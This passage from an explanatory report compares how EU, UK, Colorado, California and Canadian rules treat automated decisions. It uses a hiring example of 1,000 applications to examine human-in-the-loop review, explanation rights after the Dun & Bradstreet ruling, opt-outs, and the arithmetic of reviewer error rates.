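EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's text would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). National governments in the Council of the EU seemed to share some of that concern. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

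A less visible change stayed in the text for longer. A late-May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) contains a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) on when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. Under this recital, a company could automate the decision even if a human could also have made it. For the employer with 1,000 applications, that would remove the objection that a recruiter could have read them all in 50 hours. The right in Article 22(1) would look the same, but companies could use one of its exceptions much more easily.

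On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February. Three-way talks with the Commission can begin only after Parliament has done so, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Any line of the text can still change until the institutions agree (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

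### The AI Act's list

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that normally make a system high-risk and therefore subject to extra duties, including human oversight. In recruitment, the list includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". It also covers university admissions, the evaluation of students' learning, promotion and dismissal, eligibility for public benefits and public health care, creditworthiness, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

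The legislators thus judged in advance which decisions matter, so an applicant does not have to show how badly a particular rejection affected her. But a decision missing from the list may matter just as much. Car insurance prices are not on it, and neither is a private landlord's choice of tenants, unless the landlord's tool also evaluates creditworthiness.

The degree of automation matters less here, because a listed system is still high-risk when a human makes the final decision. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption may cover software that performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting CVs by arrival date. But it never covers a system that profiles people, and predicting how well an applicant will perform is profiling. The employer's tool is therefore high-risk for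 all 1,000 applicants, no matter how carefully the recruiter reads the 400.

The AI Act covers only AI systems, which excludes software that just carries out rules written by people. A spreadsheet that rejects everyone without a degree probably falls under Article 22 of the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation moved their start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start in 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An applicant rejected this month using a tool that the law classifies as high-risk therefore cannot yet hold the employer to the oversight duties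 for such tools.

### Colorado and "consequential decisions"

American state laws often use the term "consequential decision". Colorado made it central to a broad AI act in 2024, which would have required organisations to take steps against discrimination by high-risk systems. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, critics immediately objected to the act's scope, its burden on businesses and the uncertainty about how to comply. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending. On 14 May, before the act had taken effect, the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced it.

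The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It defines a consequential decision as one about providing something in a "covered domain", or about a consumer's "access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation for" it. The covered domains are education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services. A worse price or terms can also count if they are likely to put the service substantially out of the person's reach. "Consumer" expressly includes job applicants who live in Colorado.

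The law applies if the technology "materially influences" the decision, which requires its output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome. The law lists constraining, ranking, scoring and recommending as ways to influence a decision. Whether California's privacy regulations apply depends more on how much humans are still involved in the decision. New York City has a separate law for hiring tools.

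Such a wide definition would cover much ordinary office software, so the legislature added exclusions. The bill excludes fourteen kinds of technology, including calculators, firewalls and spell-checkers, and nine groups of activities, including routine scheduling, fraud prevention, advertising and search. If a court read "search" to include a recruiter's search for candidates, a nurse passed over in that search would have no claim under this law. The AI Act, by contrast, lists targeted job advertisements as high-risk.

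The exclusion for summaries may be the hardest to apply. A tool that someone uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review falls outside the definition of the technology. A separate, narrower exclusion for summarising does not apply if the system makes an inference that materially influences the decision. If a language model summarises a CV as "frequent job changes, may not stay long", an employer could call this a summary, but the applicant could reasonably answer that "may not stay long" is a prediction.

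The federal government has so far mostly threatened to override these state laws, which US lawyers call preemption, rather than done so. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which criticised Colorado's 2024 act and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, because that takes a valid federal law or a court ruling. Colorado enacted a replacement for the 2024 act five months after the order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026) named a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI as the obstacle that might delay the new law.

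### The 1,000 applications under each law

The table assumes that the employer and the applicants are in the place where each law applies.

| Law | The 600 whom the tool rejects | The 400 whom the recruiter sees | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | Covered; unlawful unless an exception applies | Covered if the recruiter's part is a formality, and possibly if the recruiter draws strongly on the ranking | In force and unchanged |
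| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Covered; generally lawful with safeguards | Covered only if the recruiter has no meaningful involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Covered, because the tool filters and evaluates candidates | Covered for the same reason, whatever the recruiter does | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered if the ranking is more than a trivial factor in the recruiter's choice and affects it | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

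All four laws cover the 600, though with very different consequences. The 400 are a harder case because their position depends on how the recruiter uses the ranking. If the recruiter sees their names in alphabetical order, without scores, and reads each application, a human chooses among them. An applicant rejected at that stage would have a weak claim under the GDPR, the British rules or Colorado's law, since the tool only helped her get that far. If the recruiter sees the scores and invites the top 20, the tool has largely determined who is invited. Colorado's definition clearly covers that case, but an applicant relying on Article 22 would have to extend the SCHUFA reasoning to hiring.

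### The cost of a narrow rule and of a wide one

To keep its tool and avoid Article 22, the employer could show the recruiter a list of the 600 proposed rejections with a button marked "confirm all". If the recruiter pressed it, a human would have taken part in every rejection.

This should fail legally, because neither the GDPR nor the British wording is meant to count a signature without a real review as human involvement. But the lack of review is hard to prove. An applicant who receives a letter with a recruiter's name on it cannot know whether that person spent three minutes on her application or none. A serious review, at three minutes per application, would take 30 hours, which is all the time the tool saved. The employer therefore has a strong reason to review as little as a regulator will tolerate.

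An employer can also use software without rejecting anybody automatically. Suppose the software ranks 1,000 applications, and a recruiter reads from the top and stops after 40 because she has found enough good people. The ranking determined who had a chance, since nobody read the other 960 applications. A rule limited to solely automated decisions is hard to apply here, because the employer can truthfully say that a human chose whom to interview. Colorado's law expressly covers this case, since it lists ranking as a form of influence, and the AI Act covers the tool once the Act's duties apply.

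There is still a reasonable case for the narrow rule. It covers only decisions where nobody has looked at the person, and mistakes in those are the most likely to go unnoticed. Because it covers fewer decisions, lawmakers can attach a strong consequence to it, even a ban. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, continue to apply when a human uses software as an aid. A wide rule could also produce so many notices that people stop reading them, as they do with cookie banners.

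One argument for the wide rule is that it makes little difference to an applicant whether software rejected her or ranked her 700th on a list that a recruiter stopped reading at 40. A wide rule also gives organisations less reason to hire someone merely to approve the software's decisions. Wide rules have a poor political record, though, as Colorado's 2024 act shows. That act also imposed heavy duties, so its failure is not good evidence against a wide scope alone. The act's replacement still covers tools that only rank or score, but it mostly requires organisations to inform people, keep records and offer a review where that is commercially reasonable.

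Strict duties seem harder to attach to a law with a wider scope, but a legislature can give different duties different scopes. It could require notice and records whenever software materially influences a decision, and keep the ban for decisions in which no human has assessed the person. The employer would then have to tell the 960 applicants about the ranking and record how far down the list the recruiter read. Without that record, an applicant ranked 700th would find it very hard to show that nobody had assessed her.

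## What a human reviewer must know and have the power to do

Suppose an employer's software proposes 600 rejections, and a recruiter must check each one before any letter goes out. Whether she decides anything depends on what she knows, what she can look at besides the score, and what happens when she disagrees with it. Legislators have mostly not specified these things beyond using a few adjectives. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of American bills, found that some require "review", others require "meaningful review" or "affirmative review", and others only forbid businesses to rely solely on AI.

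### Six requirements

One of the 600 is a man who wants a job maintaining lifts. The software gave him a low score because it counted three years without an employer as unemployment, but page two of his CV shows that he spent them qualifying as an electrician.

To notice this, the recruiter must know the job well enough to see that the qualification is relevant, and the software well enough to suspect that it handles gaps badly. If she knows only the job, she may assume that the software took his training into account. Knowing only the software, she could suspect that the score is wrong but couldn't tell whether it is.

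The reviewer also needs information beyond the system's output. If her screen shows only a name, a score of 31 and two buttons, she can only agree or guess, however skilled she is. In this case, the CV gives her the information she needs. Sometimes the missing fact is not in any file, and only the affected person can supply it.

Even with the CV open, the recruiter may read it to find out why the score is low, and the three-year gap will seem to explain it. To be independent, she must be able to reach her own view, which is easier if she reads the CV before seeing the score, and to disagree with the score without extra work or penalty. An employer that asks recruiters to justify every override, but never an agreement, takes away much of this independence even if it allows overrides. A reviewer can also give up her own independence. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, mentions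 contractors whom OpenAI paid to grade its models' answers. According to the news site 404 Media, several lost the work because they had used AI to do the grading.

Time is the easiest requirement to measure. If the employer allows five hours for a review that needs 30 hours, the reviewer has 30 seconds for each application and will probably never read past the first page.

If she finds the qualification, she needs the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Without that authority, she can only add a comment to the file, which her manager may not read until a week after the rejection has gone out.

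The sixth requirement is a record of the recruiter's reasons. The electrician could get his interview without one, but a record matters more when the recruiter agrees with the software, because little else shows whether the recruiter considered the case carefully. Without records, the employer would also have no way to notice that its software keeps mistaking training for unemployment. The entries need to give actual reasons, though, since 600 that say "reviewed and agreed" are little better than no record.

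The first five requirements must all hold in the same case, so moderate weaknesses in each can combine into a serious one. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 59%. An employer that spends its whole budget on training reviewers and then gives them 30 seconds per application has probably wasted most of the money.

### What the provider must build

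The AI Act divides these requirements between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. Article 14 sets out what the provider must build into the system, and Article 26 sets out whom the deployer must put in charge of it. Neither duty applies to hiring software yet.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The system must enable the person assigned to oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

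The reviewer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation for anomalies. If the maker of the hiring software had found in testing that scores are less reliable for people with gaps in their work history, it would have to tell the employer. Monitoring also includes looking for patterns that can't be seen in a single application, such as a sudden fall in the scores of everyone from one college.

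The second ability is to "remain aware" of automation bias. This demand is weak because a person can know about the bias and still show it. A provider might try to satisfy it with a warning on the screen. Hiding the score until the recruiter had written down her own view would do more to keep her judgment independent, but the article doesn't mention such designs. A regulator who wanted them would have to rely on the general requirement that people can oversee the system *effectively*.

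She must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. A score of 31 could mean a 31% chance of doing well in the job, 31 marks out of 100, or a place above 31% of the other applicants. These meanings call for different decisions, and she cannot tell which one applies if the screen shows only the number.

The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A provider can build in the controls for this, but only the employer can ensure that recruiters are not punished for using them.

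Finally, the reviewer must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. For hiring software, a safe state presumably means that no letters go out and no application lapses while the system is off. If the software treats every application still open at the deadline as rejected, stopping it could harm the applicants the button is meant to protect.

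### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match a visitor to a list of banned fans, and a single checker accepts such a false match 20% of the time. Two checkers working independently would both accept it 4% of the time. If the second checker copies the first one's approval in half of all cases, the figure rises to 12%. So most of the benefit depends on the checkers working separately. Even if they do, the real figure would probably be above 4%, because a visitor who closely resembles the banned fan is likely to fool both.

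The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but it applies only if an EU or national legislature has judged a separate check by two people to be disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Under Article 26, police who search recorded footage still may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

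### What the deployer must staff

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not mention time, but a court could read that into "support", since a recruiter with 30 seconds per application hardly has the support she needs. However, the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures identified by the provider, and an employer would surely cite that passage to defend its staffing.

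Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. Those logs may show that the recruiter confirmed a rejection at 10:42, but neither article requires her to record why.

In the electrician's case, the provider is responsible for supplying a screen that explains the score and gives access to the information behind it, details of known weaknesses, and a working override. The employer is responsible for choosing a recruiter who knows the job, training her, giving her authority to make the final decision, and limiting her workload. Neither can make up for the other's failures, because even a well-trained recruiter cannot interpret an unexplained score or use a well-designed screen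 that she has no time to read.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and are badly placed to identify risks. This is persuasive for the first half of the list. A small building firm can't find out how its hiring software treats gaps in a CV, whereas the provider can test the software on thousands of CVs. But the provider can't know how long the firm's recruiter spends on each CV.

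McClune complains that nobody has said exactly who the overseer is or how companies should meet the requirement. She writes that many companies use people they already had, including senior staff who lost their jobs and came back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may be very competent, but they are in a poor position to keep overruling the software if their renewal depends on the manager who bought it.

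### Where a qualified human takes a decision out of the rules

The AI Act requires oversight even where a human makes the final decision. Under California's privacy regulations and European data protection law, however, the rules on automated decisions do not apply when there is enough human involvement, so their scope depends on what counts as involvement.

California's regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. "Substantially replace" means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. According to the National Law Review, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

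According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, a broader earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The agency narrowed this after public comments, to concentrate on higher-risk uses and simplify compliance, and its board adopted the result in July 2025. The draft would probably have covered an employer whose recruiter reads down a software ranking and stops after 40 applications, but the final wording may well not. The agency also deleted a passage that would have had companies evaluate the need for human involvement as part of their risk assessments. It says it may revisit the definition of the technology and the list of significant decisions.

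In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities that has since become the European Data Protection Board, issued the main EU guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR. It asked for meaningful rather than token oversight, by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. It also expected the organisation to record in its impact assessment how far and at what stage humans take part, but this describes only the process, and the organisation can write it before anyone applies.

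Britain's regulator, the ICO, is more specific. Its draft guidance of March 2026 lists five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The person has to do this for every decision, so an employer that spot-checks 60 of its 600 rejections has made 540 solely automated decisions. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also says organisations should keep a record of how the human was involved.

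The fifth criterion is narrower than California's equivalent. A reviewer who rechecks the data behind the decision will find the electrician's qualification in his CV, but she may not realize that the criminal record in his file belongs to another man, since the system relied on that record too. California's phrase "any other information that is relevant" gives her a clearer reason to look beyond that data.

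The ICO found that most employers using these tools believed the software only supported their decisions, but much of the evidence suggested otherwise. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose screen marks each candidate red, amber or green and also gives access to their answers. Her training told her to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The same manager can therefore make human decisions about some candidates and rubber-stamp the software's decisions about others in one hiring round, neglecting those who most need her attention. The ICO lets employers either give every candidate real human involvement or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards.

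*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of Britain's Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, now has the same test of meaningful human involvement, except that only adverse effects make a decision significant. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report under the new body's name, still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so employers who want to follow the five criteria have only a draft to work from.

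### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's federal government bases how much human involvement a decision needs on how much harm it could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, before they use a system. The questions cover the effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. The score places the system at one of four levels.

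Under the directive's 2024 wording, software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, humans must intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision. The government proposed revisions to the directive in November 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive also applies to systems that only assist, including where an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign.

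This puts human attention where mistakes do the most harm, which a rule that treats all significant decisions alike cannot do. Its weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. Not knowing how serious or lasting the harm might be therefore lowers the level, and the decision may then be made without a human.

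| Requirement | EU AI Act | EU guidance on the GDPR | UK draft guidance | California | Canada, 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competence and training | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Training, with more at higher levels |
| Information beyond the output | Not stated | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Any other relevant information | Not stated |
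| Independence | Awareness of automation bias; separate checks of face matches | More than a token gesture | Real influence on the outcome | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time | Perhaps part of "support" | Not stated | Review must come before the decision applies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Authority | To override, reverse or stop | To change the decision | To alter the decision | To make or change the decision | Final decision at levels III and IV |
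| Record of reasons | System logs only | Human role described in the impact assessment | Record of how the human was involved | Not part of the test | Explanation to the person, with more at higher levels |

The rules agree most on competence and authority. An organisation can show both with documents, such as a training certificate and a job description. The rules cover independence and time least, and these depend on how the office runs day to day.

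### Mere presence, and the duty to inquire

The Joint Committee's report of 14 September 2026 comes closer to filling these gaps. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its statement that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to count as meaningful involvement. The committee says a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a British government department but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on that view within the time available. An override that people do not understand, or that their managers discourage, provides little assurance.

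None of this is law. The committee asked for an AI bill and a new regulator, and the government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline.

Some lawyers find a similar duty for public officials in a much older case about schools. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan to turn grammar schools into comprehensives. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. In the judgment, reported in 1977, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Lawyers call the duty to take such steps the *Tameside* duty of inquiry.

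An official's duty to inform herself about whatever is relevant to a decision arguably extends to software. If she refuses someone housing support mainly because of a risk score, she has to find out what the score measures and how often it is wrong about people in the claimant's position. An official who knows neither has no basis for relying on it so heavily. The duty would apply even where a human plainly makes the decision, so it does not depend on the meaning of "solely automated", and Parliament would not need to pass new legislation.

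It is less clear how much understanding the duty requires. Courts let the public body decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have been satisfied with the information it had. The High Court repeated this test in 2014, in a dispute over where to rebury Richard III. Under that test, an official would probably need to know the score's purpose, error rate and known weaknesses, but not how the model works internally. Her department might reply that its experts made the necessary inquiries when they bought the system. That would be a reasonable answer about the system in general, but not about a claimant whose circumstances the experts never considered. The duty binds only public bodies, so the electrician could not use it against a private employer.

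### No minimum time and no required detection rate

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires reviewers to catch a particular share of a system's errors. Spending thirty seconds on each application is therefore not a breach in itself, although a regulator could use it as evidence that the recruiter's involvement was not meaningful.

This makes it hard to tell good oversight from bad. Imagine two employers with the same software, training course and written authority to override. Recruiters at the first catch 60 of every 100 wrongful rejections, while recruiters at the second catch five. An inspector who checks only the paperwork will pass both. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of whether oversight works. As long as the law sets no target, a company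 has little reason to pay for anything beyond the checklist. It may even prefer not to know, since a study showing a 5% detection rate would be awkward evidence in court.

Leaving out numerical standards is defensible. Some applications take ten seconds to judge properly and others take an hour, and a recruiter can meet a three-minute minimum by leaving the file open while doing something else. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors is harder still, because someone has to establish which outputs were wrong.

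A required detection rate would also be a poor standard by itself, because a reviewer could meet it by overturning every output. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40 of them but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct outputs. She Removes 40 errors and adds 45, which raises the total from 100 to 105. Review reduces the number of errors only when e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of those that she corrects, and f is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. This condition is harder to meet when the system is more accurate, because d must be more than nine times f when e is 10%, but more than 99 times f when e is 1%.

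The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. Wrongly rejecting the electrician may deprive him of a career, while interviewing an unsuitable candidate takes an hour of the employer's time. A legislature that cared mainly about wrongful rejections could accept many unnecessary interviews to prevent one wrongful rejection. It would still have to say how many, and it would need measurements of both of the reviewer's rates in practice to know whether the arrangement met that standard.

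Lawmakers could make each deployer set its own number rather than choose one for every kind of decision. An employer, for example, would state beforehand how long a review should take and which errors it expected recruiters to catch, and then keep the results. If it claimed that a recruiter spent three minutes on each of 600 applications, an inspector could check the recruiter's timesheet for the 30 hours that would take.

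## Notice, opting out and review after the decision

Suppose the recruiter confirms the electrician's rejection and the letter goes out. The electrician may still be able to get the decision reversed, but he has to find out that software scored him, learn why the score was low, reach a person at the employer, have that person review his case afresh, and get a useful result, such as the interview. If he assumes that a recruiter read his CV, he has no reason to ask about software. If he never learns that the software misread his three years of training, he may send better references instead of his certificate.

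If a late step in this chain fails, the earlier steps are wasted. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, describes a patient whose hospital denied her pain medication because its software had confused her medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation, but her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. In another example, software wrongly flagged unemployment claims as fraudulent, and the authorities withheld people's wages and seized their tax returns without giving them a chance to explain or a review by a person.

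### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. She spent years trying to find out the reasons for the rating. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency's explanation was not enough for her to understand her score.

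That ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, which could hardly be the basis for refusing her a cheap phone contract. It referred the case to the CJEU, which answered in February 2025. By then 64 months had passed since the first ruling, and few people would go to court for that long over a contract that would have cost 640 euros in all.

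### The explanation a person is owed

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. The court linked this right to Article 22(3), because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it.

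An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU found that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

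For example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has lived there for six years, she knows which record to correct. If one year is right, she can argue that it is weak evidence of whether she will pay 10 euros a month. But such an explanation covers only the changes it mentions. If a different age or sex would also have changed the result, the agency could truthfully cite her address while hiding the factor most worth contesting. A regulator should therefore ask how the agency chose its example.

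The CJEU also limited the use of trade secrets to refuse access. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a business secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This process is slow for a dispute over a phone contract, and the person still has to argue about information she may never see.

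### What each provision covers

| Step | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22(3) | UK GDPR, Article 22C | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that a system was used | Company must disclose automated decision-making | Company must provide information about the decision | Not covered |
| Getting reasons | Explanation of the procedure and principles applied | Level of detail not stated | Role of the system and main elements of the decision |
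| Reaching a human | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fresh review | Right to give a view and contest; no standard for the review | Same | No |
| Remedy | Compensation under a separate article | Not stated | No |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not cover automated decisions that a statute authorises, and the statute must then contain its own safeguards. Britain's Article 22C, from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, covers all significant, solely automated decisions. Ministers can add details by regulation, such as when a company must respond.

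Both provisions give a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the data, so the reviewer can be one of its employees. Neither requires that employee to disregard the score or start with an open mind. A further difficulty arises when a credit agency's score counts as the decision, as it did in the SCHUFA case. Someone at the agency could correct CK's score, but only the phone operator could give her the contract.

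The same British act lets police forces skip the safeguards for certain reasons, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The affected person gets a review but may not know about the decision, in which case she cannot supply a fact that would have changed it.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. It can help an applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at a ranking, even if the recruiter had a real part in the decision. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not give the applicant anyone to take the explanation to. A contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc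 argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the postponement to December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk. A deployer could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet cover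 any of them. For most systems already on the market by that date, the act's rules apply only if the design later changes significantly. An employer that keeps its old ranking tool might therefore never owe the electrician an explanation under Article 86.

### Refusing automation in advance

From 1 January 2027, Californians will be able to refuse some automated decisions before they are made. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a business to give notice before it uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision. The notice must name the specific decision and explain how to opt out and what happens to people who do. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business has 15 business days to stop. It must normally wait a year before asking that person to reconsider, and it may not retaliate against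 them.

Under one of the three exceptions, a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The regulations are more specific about this reviewer than the European provisions are. The reviewer must meet much the same conditions as California sets for human involvement, and must also consider whatever the person submits. An appeal is a fair substitute for an opt-out if correcting a mistake late is as good as correcting it early, but otherwise the person has lost the chance to avoid the mistake.

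The other exceptions cover admission and hiring, and the allocation of work and pay. The hiring exception applies only if the business uses the technology solely to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The electrician's employer could rely on this exception and offer him neither an opt-out nor an appeal. He could still ask how the software produced his score. The business may leave trade secrets out of its answer, and the rules on such requests do not require it to show those secrets to a court or regulator first. He might argue that a tool that counts training as unemployment does not work, but he would need evidence about other applicants to show that it fails generally.

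The White House's Blueprint had made a broader proposal that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", and that the alternative should be timely and not unreasonably burdensome. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the Blueprint's influence on a memo from President Biden's budget office, which required federal agencies to adopt minimum risk-management practices before using AI. President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the Blueprint is now on an archived website labelled as historical material. Trump's budget office nevertheless issued its own memo with minimum practices, which Friedler and Selbst trace to the same origins. Some of the Blueprint's approach therefore survives inside the federal government, but private employers and banks never had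 to follow it. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) still suggested that the administration adopt it.

### When the human route is slower

A right to a human decision may be worth little if the human takes too long. Suppose a bank's software answers a mortgage application in a minute and a loan officer takes three weeks. The applicant believes that the software wrongly refuses 10% of people like her and the officer only 5%. If a wrongful refusal would cost her 2,000 euros, choosing the officer would save her 100 euros on average. But if the wait would cost her more than that, perhaps because an interest-rate offer expires, it makes sense for her to choose the software, even though she trusts it less.

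California's regulations require the opt-out request to be easy, but the section on opting out sets no deadline for the human decision that follows. A bank could therefore keep almost everyone on the automated route by letting human decisions take a long time, without refusing any request to opt out. An applicant might call a deliberate delay retaliation, but that would be harder to argue if the delay arose because the bank employed only two loan officers.

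The human alternative should be fast enough that someone who chooses it can still get what she applied for. Requiring it to match the speed of software would go too far, since people take longer and their time costs money. A three-week wait is too long for a buyer whose seller wants an answer by Friday, but it may be fine for someone refinancing a loan with a year left to run. The Blueprint asked organisations to report average and maximum waiting times and how many people chose the human alternative. Together, those figures could help show whether delays discourage people from opting out. If 2% of a bank's applicants opted out when the wait was three weeks and 20% did when it was two days, the bank would have little basis for claiming that the 98% who didn't opt out during the longer wait preferred software.

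### Forty corrections out of a thousand

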